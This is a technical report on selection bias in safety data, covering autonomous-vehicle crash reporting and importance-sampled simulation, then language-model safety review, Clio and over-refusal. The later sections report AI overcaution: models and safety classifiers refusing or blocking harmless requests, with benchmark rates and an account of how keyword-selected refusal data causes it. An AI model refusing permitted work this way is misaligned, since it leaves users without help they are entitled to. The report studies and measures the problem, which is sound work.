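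Dufournet and colleagues applied this reasoning to a study of 2,870 fatal crashes in France, which had found an odds ratio of 17.8 for alcohol. In data from the same crashes, drivers with at least 0.5 grams of alcohol per liter of blood were traveling about 14 kilometers per hour faster than others. The true effect of alcohol is therefore probably larger than the study found.

Dufournet (2018), in *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, calculated how large selection bias could be under a range of assumptions. The true odds ratio differed from the estimate by a factor of one to five. For something that makes people drive much more slowly, the estimate could even make a protective factor look dangerous. These results come from an assumed model of how crashes happen, not from measurements.

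The same kind of selection affects what NHTSA learned about Autopilot. NHTSA could tell how the driver had responded in 135 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. A driver who brakes earlier hits more slowly and is less likely to set off an airbag, so NHTSA is less likely to learn of the crash. The 82% figure is therefore probably higher than the share of inattentive drivers in all Autopilot crashes. Near-crash data understate inattention, because a near-crash requires someone to react.

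NHTSA's main conclusion doesn't depend on this percentage. In 59 of the 109 such crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Those crashes were serious and probably avoidable, no matter how many milder ones are missing from the data.

### Waymo's matched thresholds

Waymo's safety comparison avoids most of these problems. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, calculated human crash rates from state mileage data and police reports. It matched them to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. It took Waymo's crashes from the public reports that the company files under the federal order. No driver switches the system on for easy miles or off just before a crash, so the choice of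 attribution window hardly matters.

In its latest figures, Waymo applies each crash threshold to both its own cars and the human drivers it compares them with. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver in five cities. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 357 fewer, which implies about 78 crashes instead of an expected 435. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the estimate is sensitive to chance, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

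The matching isn't perfect, because Waymo's cars are newer than most of the cars around them and the study's summary doesn't mention matching by age. Even if newer cars alone halved the human rate, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer airbag crashes. Unreported crashes, on the other hand, make human drivers look safer in police data than they are. NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. The unreported share is probably smaller for crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag.

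### What companies must report

Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the federal reporting thresholds. They are stricter for automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, than for driver-assistance systems, such as FSD. The 30-second window applies to both and also covers failed attempts to switch the system on.

| Result of the crash | Driver-assistance system | Automated driving system |
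|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to a hospital, or airbag deployment in any vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
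| Only lesser damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | Monthly report |

The order requires a company to report crashes that it learns of from customers, lawsuits or the news, not just from telemetry. This should recover some of the crashes in which the antenna broke. The rule about pedestrians and cyclists also matters, because hitting a person may not fire an airbag.

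A crash with FSD on requires no federal report if a car is towed but no one is injured and no airbag deploys. Researchers therefore can't use the federal reports to compare Tesla's tow-away crashes with the national tow-away data. They can compare the two only at the airbag-deployment threshold or a higher one.

The order doesn't require mileage either, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the federal data for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. Checking that claim requires mileage figures, which for FSD come from Tesla.

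Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Koopman says Tesla redacts its reports more heavily than any other company. Without the version name, a reader may not know whether a crash involved FSD or Autopilot. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three additional fatal crashes found in the federal filings and ask how much the public can learn from redacted records.

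In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized Tesla's statistics for the tow-away comparison, the age of the comparison fleet, the five-second window and the gaps in telemetry (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's claims and why it allows the redactions. They also want companies to report miles driven, fleet size, road types, operating conditions, the methods behind any public safety claim, and incidents that don't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

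NHTSA had already rejected several of these ideas in May, when it sought to renew the order for three years. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and said that collecting fleet mileage would change the order's focus and make reporting more burdensome. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider the 30-second window then. Mileage by road type would let outsiders recalculate the rates in Tesla's table, but they would still need to know when and why drivers switch FSD off.

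## Importance sampling in simulated crash tests

Crashes are too rare on real roads to test new driving software quickly. According to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016), people in the United States drove about 530,000 miles for every police-reported crash in 2013 and 99 million miles for every fatal one. At an average driver's mileage, that is one reported crash every 38 years and one fatal crash every 6,877 years. Simulated miles are cheaper, but most of them are also uneventful if the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic.

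In importance sampling, engineers fill the simulation with dangerous traffic and then correct for the excess mathematically. This can skew the data as much as any trigger, but the engineers choose the skew themselves, so they know how much more often each scenario appears in the simulation than in natural traffic. They can also give every scenario that could end in a crash some chance of appearing. With a fleet trigger, they usually have to estimate each scenario's chance of being included, which may be zero for some.

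### How the weights work

Let x be a scenario, such as another car cutting in at a given speed, distance and time. Let f(x) be its probability in natural traffic, and let crash(x) be 1 if the tested car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The tested car's crash probability is the sum of f(x) × crash(x) over all scenarios.

The engineers draw scenarios from a more dangerous distribution, q. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves each term of the sum unchanged:

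f(x) × crash(x) = q(x) × [f(x)/q(x)] × crash(x).

The crash probability is therefore also an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each crash weighted by f(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the engineers run n scenarios from q, add up f(x)/q(x) for the runs that end in a crash, and divide by n. A crash scenario that is a thousand times as common in the simulation as on the road counts as a thousandth of a crash. Active testing uses similar weights but picks from a fixed pool of scenes, while a simulator can generate new ones.

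Suppose the crash probability P is one in a million. In ordinary simulation, the relative error of the estimate is

√((1 − P) / (n × P)),

so an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs. Now suppose that q makes crashes occur in 10% of runs and that each crash has the same weight, 1/100,000. The estimate is still 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. A constant weight doesn't affect the relative error, so the formula applies with P = 0.1, and 900 runs are enough.

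The ideal q would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. As with the ideal probabilities in active testing, engineers would need to already know the quantity they want to estimate to build it, but they can try to approximate it.

### A second kind of crash

Suppose the car can also crash in a second way that is just as likely on the road, but that q produces in only one run in a billion. The true crash probability is then two in a million. In 900 runs, the engineers will almost certainly see only the first kind of crash. They will estimate one in a million, give or take 20%, and nothing in their data will show that the true probability is twice as high.

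The method is still correct on average, but this is no help in practice. The second kind of crash has a weight of 1,000 (one in a million divided by one in a billion), so if it happened once in 900 runs, it would raise the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability. About one in a million sets of 900 runs would give this result, and it would balance the underestimates in all the others.

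The table compares four ways of drawing scenarios for this car.

| Source of scenarios | Runs needed for 10% error | Likely estimate from 900 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 50 million | 0 |
| q, aimed at the first kind of crash | 25 billion | 1 in a million |
| 90% from q, 10% from natural traffic | 250 million | 1 in a million |
| Half aimed at each kind of crash | 900 | 2 in a million |

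The natural traffic in the third row works like a random baseline. It keeps every weight below about 10, but only a tenth of the runs have a realistic chance of producing the second kind of crash. The sampling method in the last row is far better, but it requires the engineers to know that the second kind exists.

### Cut-ins on Michigan roads

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to cars that cut in ahead of an automated vehicle. Their traffic data came from Safety Pilot, a program that recorded everyday driving in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The team extracted 403,581 lane changes from the recordings of the 98 cars that had the necessary sensors. In about 174,000 of these lane changes, the gap to the car cutting in was shrinking.

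The team described each lane change by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. They fitted curves to these measurements to obtain f. They found q with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, shifts q toward the scenarios that ended badly, and repeats.

The tested vehicle was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The team based the braking on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60 and cautioned that their version might not represent the real system well. They counted a conflict when the vehicle came too close to the other car, for example within 30 feet of its rear bumper. They estimated the chance of a moderate or worse injury from the difference between the two vehicles' speeds at impact.

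| Event | Miles in natural traffic | Miles in accelerated test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,800 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

These are the distances needed to estimate each rate to within 20% with 80% confidence. Importance sampling accounts for only part of the speed-up. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the miles between lane changes. The method helps more with crashes and injuries because they are rarer.

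The accelerated conflict rate converged to the rate from ordinary simulation, as it should. But the study covers only frontal collisions with a car that cuts in at a constant speed. With so few variables and only one kind of crash, there is little risk of overlooking another kind within the model.

### Training the surrounding traffic

A longer drive among many cars involves thousands of decisions, so engineers can't fit q with a few curves. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose q as the simulation runs. Every tenth of a second, the program identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the tested car and a hostile maneuver that vehicle could make, such as cutting in. The network sets the probability of that maneuver. The other vehicles' maneuvers keep their natural probabilities,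 taken from Michigan driving data.

Suppose a driver would naturally make the hostile maneuver once in 10,000 such moments, and the network raises this to one in ten. At each such moment, the program multiplies the run's weight by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, if the vehicle makes the maneuver, and by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, if it doesn't.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a score that Feng and colleagues derived from the variance of the estimated crash rate. A run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash gets a penalty that grows with its weight. The network therefore does best when it makes likely crashes happen often, each with a small weight.

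Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost none of the training data was relevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues solved this with dense reinforcement learning, which drops uneventful moments from the data. They define a moment as uneventful if no action by the surrounding vehicles would change the expected outcome, but in practice they identified these moments by estimating the crash risk over the next second or so. In a trial where the only goal was to cause crashes, this filter removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

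This filter is in effect a trigger, but a harmless one if it works as defined. Feng and colleagues proved that the dropped moments contribute nothing on average to the direction in which training adjusts the network, so dropping them removes noise without skewing what the network learns. Nobody has a comparable proof for the uneventful miles that a fleet discards.

The method depends on three conditions:

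- Every scenario that could lead to a crash in natural traffic must keep a probability above zero under q. The network can set the hostile maneuver's probability only between 0.001 and 0.999, so natural behavior always remains possible.
- The filter must keep all the moments that matter. If it misses some, vehicles drive naturally there, so the final estimate is still correct on average, but those crashes stay as rare as in ordinary simulation.
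- The training runs must come from a separate, fixed policy, which made the hostile maneuver with probability 0.01 at each critical moment. When the network generated its own training runs, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A network that stops trying a maneuver never sees the crashes it causes, and so never receives a penalty for missing them.

A fleet trigger that relies on the current model's output has the same weakness.

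The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The tests in the last two rows used a real car running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, on test tracks with virtual traffic around it.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
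| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Thousands of physical tests would have been too much work, so the team replaced its traffic model with a simpler one for the track trials. The much larger speed-ups in those trials are therefore not evidence that the method works better with a real car.

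To check for bias, Feng and colleagues compared the weighted results for the two-lane highway with 234 million ordinary simulated tests. The overall crash rate, crash types and impact speeds agreed within the precision of the estimates. But at the natural rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million tests, the ordinary simulation would have produced only about 37 crashes. A crash type that made up 3% of the total would probably have appeared once or not at all, so this check can't rule out that the weighted results omit some uncommon crash types.

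### Crashes the sampler misses

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a sampler can miss half the dangerous cases and still appear accurate. The proof uses a bell curve with dangerous cases at both ends. As a driving example, suppose X is how late another car merges, in standard deviations from the average, and the tested car crashes if X is above 4 or below −4. Each kind of crash has a natural probability of about one in 32,000.

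The engineers center q on 4, so about half the runs end in a late-merge crash. The chance of drawing a value below −4 is now about 6 in 10 quadrillion, which is above zero, as the theory requires, but too small for any feasible test to include an early merge. Arief and colleagues showed that as the danger thresholds move outward, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the runs will very probably grow far more slowly, so the usual accuracy check gives no warning.

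They found the same problem in an experiment with a known answer and two separate regions of failure. A cross-entropy search that used a single bell curve found only one of the regions, and its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its calculated relative error was usually under 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies the runs that come closest to failure, gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two bell curves did well, but an engineer wouldn't normally know how many curves to use.

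Arief and colleagues address this by calculating an upper bound on the crash probability. They assume that any scenario more extreme than a crash scenario is also a crash scenario. So if the tested car copes when the car ahead brakes at 6 meters per second squared from 20 meters away, it would also cope with gentler braking at longer distances. The method counts every scenario that no safe run covers in this way as a crash, even if the car might have handled it. A neural network smooths the boundary between safe and crash scenarios without extending the safe side. The method then finds the most likely scenario in each part of the crash region and samples around all of them.

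Apart from sampling error, the bound can be too high but not too low. In a simulated car-following test, Arief and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimated that ordinary simulation would take 3.7 months. The guarantee depends on the assumption, which traffic often violates. For example, a pedestrian who crosses at a brisk walk may be hit, while one who runs gets across in time. The method also requires scenarios whose random variables follow bell curves or similar distributions, although Arief and colleagues expect that it can be extended.

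Several recent methods try to find more of the failures. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, compare adaptive samplers to search programs that get stuck at a local optimum. Their method keeps groups of samples in separate failure regions, then builds q from all of them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a q with heavier tails, which more often draws scenarios far from the known failures. In a test with three failure regions, a light-tailed sampler missed the third and gave a biased estimate. Heavier tails made the third region easier to find but didn't guarantee finding it.

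A search that causes many collisions can still find few kinds of failure. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested commercial self-driving truck software by adding errors to its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. Ordinary simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which rules out only collision rates above about 0.15%. A reinforcement-learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of its 300 test runs but tended to repeat one pattern of error. A generative model trained on the most dangerous errors caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but those failures were more varied and more likely to occur. Warner and colleagues used both methods to find failures, not to estimate a crash rate.

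Another difficulty is that engineers often choose q by predicting where the tested car will fail. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the car's software as a black box, so they predict failures with a model of a human driver. Their test therefore makes maneuvers more frequent if they would endanger a human driver, but keeps maneuvers that would confuse only the software no more frequent than in real traffic. This matters because, in a study they cite, more than 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

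### Weights that grow too large

Even if q covers every kind of crash, a few runs can dominate the estimate. A run's weight is a product with one factor for each decision, so small changes compound. Suppose a simulated driver has a 50–50 choice at each of 600 moments in a one-minute drive, and q changes the odds to 55–45. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 416. By a standard formula, a million such runs give about as much information about an ordinary average as 2,400 unweighted runs. If q changes only six of the 600 choices, a million runs give about as much information as 940,000 unweighted runs.

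This is why Feng and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, alter one vehicle's behavior at a few critical moments and leave the rest of the traffic alone. Each unchanged decision contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. But crashes without any altered behavior can still be a problem. In Feng and colleagues' two-lane test, the average weight of a crash was about 0.00005, so a crash in a run where everyone drove naturally, with a weight of about 1, would count as much as 20,000 typical crashes.

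Another remedy is to set a floor on q. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this at each step, which caps that step's weight. In a small grid world with a true failure rate of about 0.4%, the method settled on the right answer after about 550 runs, compared with 19,300 for ordinary simulation. Giving q heavy tails has a similar effect, because q then stays large relative to f in unusual scenarios. Both remedies use some runs on scenarios that are probably harmless.

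### A traffic model fitted to selected data

The weights correct the skew from sampling with q, but not errors in f. If a company fits f to a triggered log, the weighted crash rate converges to the same skewed average that the raw log would give. For example, if abrupt cut-ins are rare but cause all the crashes, and a trigger saves them 18 times as often as gentle ones, the simulated crash rate per cut-in will be nearly 18 times too high. More runs will narrow the error bar but won't correct this bias.

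Data collected without a deliberate trigger can also leave out important cases. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) notes that the available driving data often contain only typical behavior. Zhao and colleagues' rules for extracting lane changes required a gap of at least 0.1 meters, so f excludes cars that cut in with no gap.

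The rare end of f is also partly a guess. Zhao and colleagues fitted two standard curves, the exponential and the Pareto, to the inverse of time to collision, which is larger when danger is closer. Both fitted almost equally well, and the researchers chose the exponential because it was simpler. But the two can differ greatly in the extreme cases that cause crashes. With a shape parameter of 0.1 and the same average, the Pareto makes a value above 12 times the average 34 times as likely as the exponential does.

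*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that simulators usually vary physical conditions independently and so fail to produce dangerous combinations realistically. Suppose slippery roads, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of driving. If they were independent, all three would coincide once in a million moments. If a tenth of slippery driving also involved the other two, perhaps because of heavy rain, they would coincide once in a thousand. A simulator that matched the frequency of each hazard but treated them as independent would then make the combination a thousand times too rare.

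One response is to fit f to crash records as well as to ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the real one. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

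This match is weak evidence for the model, because the team had tuned it to crash statistics. The Michigan figure may also be too low, since state crash data normally consist of police reports, which miss many minor crashes. If the simulator counts every contact, tuning it to reported crashes would make its traffic safer than real traffic.

None of this changes the conclusion for the system they tested. A newer version of Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 simulated miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary simulation would produce 100 such crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. A car about as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce the same number, so importance sampling would save a great deal of work. But a twofold error in f could then determine whether the car appeared safer or more dangerous than a person.

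*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes *CrashSim*, which also uses crash records. It looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should make the simulated mistakes more realistic, but only for the kinds of crash in the records.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, without using f to weight scenarios by how often they occur. The result doesn't depend on a traffic model, but it isn't a crash rate, because very rare scenarios count as much as daily ones. It also depends on the choice of variables, because the same scenarios take up a different volume when described by time to collision than by its inverse.

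Engineers who keep f can correct it later without repeating the simulations, provided they saved each scenario and its probability under q. They can put a better f into the weights and recalculate the crash rate. This works as long as q produced enough of the crashes that the new f makes more common.

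## Flagged conversations in language-model safety

Text takes up far less space than lidar or video, so a chatbot company can store its conversations more easily than a carmaker can store its driving data. But companies still use classifiers and keyword rules to select which conversations people review, and they use the reviewed conversations to train and test later models. If privacy rules allow a company to keep the rest, it can search them later for what the classifiers and keyword rules missed.

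### Choosing what to label

Suppose 200 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 5,000 conversations, of which 120 are harmful. Reviewers would find a harmful conversation in about one of every 42 flagged conversations, compared with about one of every 5,000 chosen at random. They would have to read about 600,000 random conversations to find 120 harmful ones.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation system for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The pipeline uses active learning to capture rare events. The arithmetic above shows why a random sample alone would contain too few of them.

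However, a classifier retrained on its own flags learns nothing from the 80 harmful conversations it missed. If most of them are in a language it handles poorly, for example, the next version will probably handle that language poorly too. Reviewers can find some of the 80 by also labeling conversations the classifier was unsure about. They can find the ones it confidently scored as harmless only through a random sample or another search method.

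Anthropic built one such method, Clio. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details, and the system groups similar descriptions into clusters. Another model then checks each cluster's summary for private information. Anthropic compared these clusters with its existing safety flags, and *Clio* (2024) reports both harmful conversations that the flags had missed and harmless ones that had been flagged. Clustering can reveal both kinds of error because it groups conversations by content, whether or not they were flagged, so possible errors show up as harmful clusters with few flags or harmless clusters with many.

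Clio applies its own threshold, removing clusters with few conversations or few users to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. At that cutoff, if the 80 missed conversations formed four clusters of 20, Clio would remove all four. Lowering the cutoff would reveal rarer harms but make it easier to identify the people in a cluster.

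### How safety examples can teach a model to react to words

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which a model may refuse because of the word "kill".

An early experiment linked this behavior to the amount of safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open model, to follow instructions. When they made about 3% of the examples (a few hundred) safety demonstrations, the model became much safer and did about as well as before on standard tests of capability and helpfulness. With too many of these demonstrations, models began to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. Standard tests are unlikely to reveal this problem because few of their questions sound dangerous.

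A hypothetical training set shows how the amount of safety data could matter. A company starts with 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 200 of these requests happen to include an alarming word such as "kill" or "bomb". It then adds harmful requests paired with refusals. It found the harmful requests with a keyword filter, so they all include an alarming word.

| Refusals added | Training examples with an alarming word | Share of these that are refusals |
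|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 33% |
| 600 | 800 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 91% |

Suppose that only 5% of requests with these words are harmful in ordinary use. With 600 refusals, a model that refused every such request based on the words alone would be right 75% of the time in training but only 5% of the time in use. Real models also use the rest of the sentence, but they need examples that show when it matters, and this dataset contains few.

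The keyword filter alone selects on inputs, which a flexible model can handle. The damage comes when reviewers then keep the harmful requests and discard the false alarms, because this makes selection depend on both the input and the label. Zadrozny considered that combination the hardest to correct.

The obvious remedy is to use the discarded requests. If 5% of flagged requests are harmful, a filter that flags 600 harmful requests also flags 11,400 harmless ones. Adding 1,000 of these, with helpful answers, would reduce the share of refusals among alarmingly worded examples from 75% to 33%.

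This doesn't help with harmful requests phrased in calm language, which the filter never catches. A model that has learned to react to alarming words may answer these requests, and a test set built with the same filter won't reveal the failure.

Researchers have also tried changing what training rewards. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores to set the reward for a response to a harmless prompt. One model scores how helpful the response is, and another scores how much it refuses, from a direct answer to a "shutdown" that also refuses related safe requests. Some of the harmless prompts must still sound dangerous, or the model being trained can earn the reward without learning to distinguish prompts that sound dangerous from those that are. *Please refuse to answer me!* instead changes how an already trained model chooses each word of its answer,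 so it requires no new training examples.

### Over-refusal rates in 2026

XSTest and OR-Bench are sets of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on these and other public test sets in August 2026. Two judge models from other companies classified each answer, and Jordan counted an answer as a refusal only if both classified it as one. The table gives results for five of the models. The prompts in HarmBench are harmful, so a high refusal rate is good on that set.

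| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked prompts | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

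XSTest no longer separates these models, but the harder sets do. Haiku 4.5 refuses more harmful prompts than any of the others, and also more harmless ones, as a model that reacts to alarming language would. But a model can refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash writes refusals to far more of the harmful prompts than Opus 5 does, yet refuses about the same share of the harmless ones.

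The second row adds prompts that Anthropic's classifier stopped before or during Opus 5's answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped about 74% of the harmless prompts that went unanswered. Retraining the model to refuse less would not get these prompts answered, because the trigger that flags a request also blocks it.

Wording seems to explain less of models' behavior now than it did in 2023. Jordan took 265 borderline requests for something usable, such as instructions or a script, that a model sometimes refused, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four attempts. A model that reacted to the topic alone would have kept refusing many of them. But the rewriting also changed the words, so it doesn't fully separate wording from purpose.

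Keyword rules are also unreliable for counting refusals. A rule that looks for phrases that typically open a refusal counted refusals on 32.8% of all prompts for GPT-5 mini, while the judges counted 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, the rule counted only 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because that model words its refusals more conversationally.

Companies' own tests can give much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model refused 0% of harmless requests through the programming interface and 0.34% on claude.ai, where it also receives Anthropic's standing instructions. These tests left out the production classifiers. In the same tests, Opus 5 refused 0.09% through the programming interface. Its over-refusal rate therefore ranges from 0.09% to 15.7% depending on who chose the harmless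 prompts, not counting blocks.

Fable 5.1 also gave harmless responses to only 94.7% of harmful requests through the API, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5. The instructions on claude.ai raised Fable 5.1's rate to 99.5%, but also caused the extra 0.34% of refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. In discussing these results, neither company credits a particular change in training, so it is unclear whether better selection of examples, different rewards or more capable models reduced over-refusal.

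When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the model's safeguard classifiers conservatively. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests, and passed the question to an older model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Fable 5.1 allows people to search source code for security flaws, and its cyber safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

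OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The additional blocks could include many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the friction for legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### What the system cards measure

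OpenAI's main safety tests use prompts selected for difficulty. The GPT-5 system card says that recent models performed almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard test, so the test no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, built from conversations with users. The GPT-6 Astra card describes these tests as "deliberately created to be difficult" and built around cases that existing models weren't yet handling well. The card also says that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

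This warning also applies to comparisons between models. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expected those earlier models to score lower. PDM-Closed has a similar handicap on Test14-hard. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Those prompts help show whether Astra's defenses generalize, but they don't remove the earlier models' handicap.

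Anthropic's test set contains harmful and harmless requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model refused 0% of the harmless requests in this set, but this rate does not measure how often it over-refuses in ordinary conversations.

In one test of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sampled conversations about finding security flaws from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. These probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, much as Tesla's patented trigger classifiers do. The flagged conversations probably look more suspicious than most security work, so the safeguards may block a larger share of them. For another test, Anthropic used a language model to identify purely defensive conversations in a general mixture of cyber-related ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did.

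The GPT-5.6 card reports results from a difficult test and a forecast for ordinary traffic. For the forecast, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each, and labeled the responses automatically. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would violate its harassment policy. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

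On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as earlier ones except on gore. The forecast showed significant changes only for sexual content and mental health. The disagreement may be partly due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories. Tests on difficult prompts can also miss a change that occurs mainly in ordinary conversations.

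### Forecasts from ordinary conversations

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million conversations. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They then used a grading model to check the response for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After each release, they used the same grading method to measure how often the misbehavior actually occurred.

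The researchers compared these forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The existing tests did so in seven, about as well as chance. This comparison is the closest equivalent in language models to testing a planner on random driving as well as on past failures.

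The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better than those from the existing tests in six of nine categories. But on average it was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. In the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which matter most before a release, it beat that assumption in eight.

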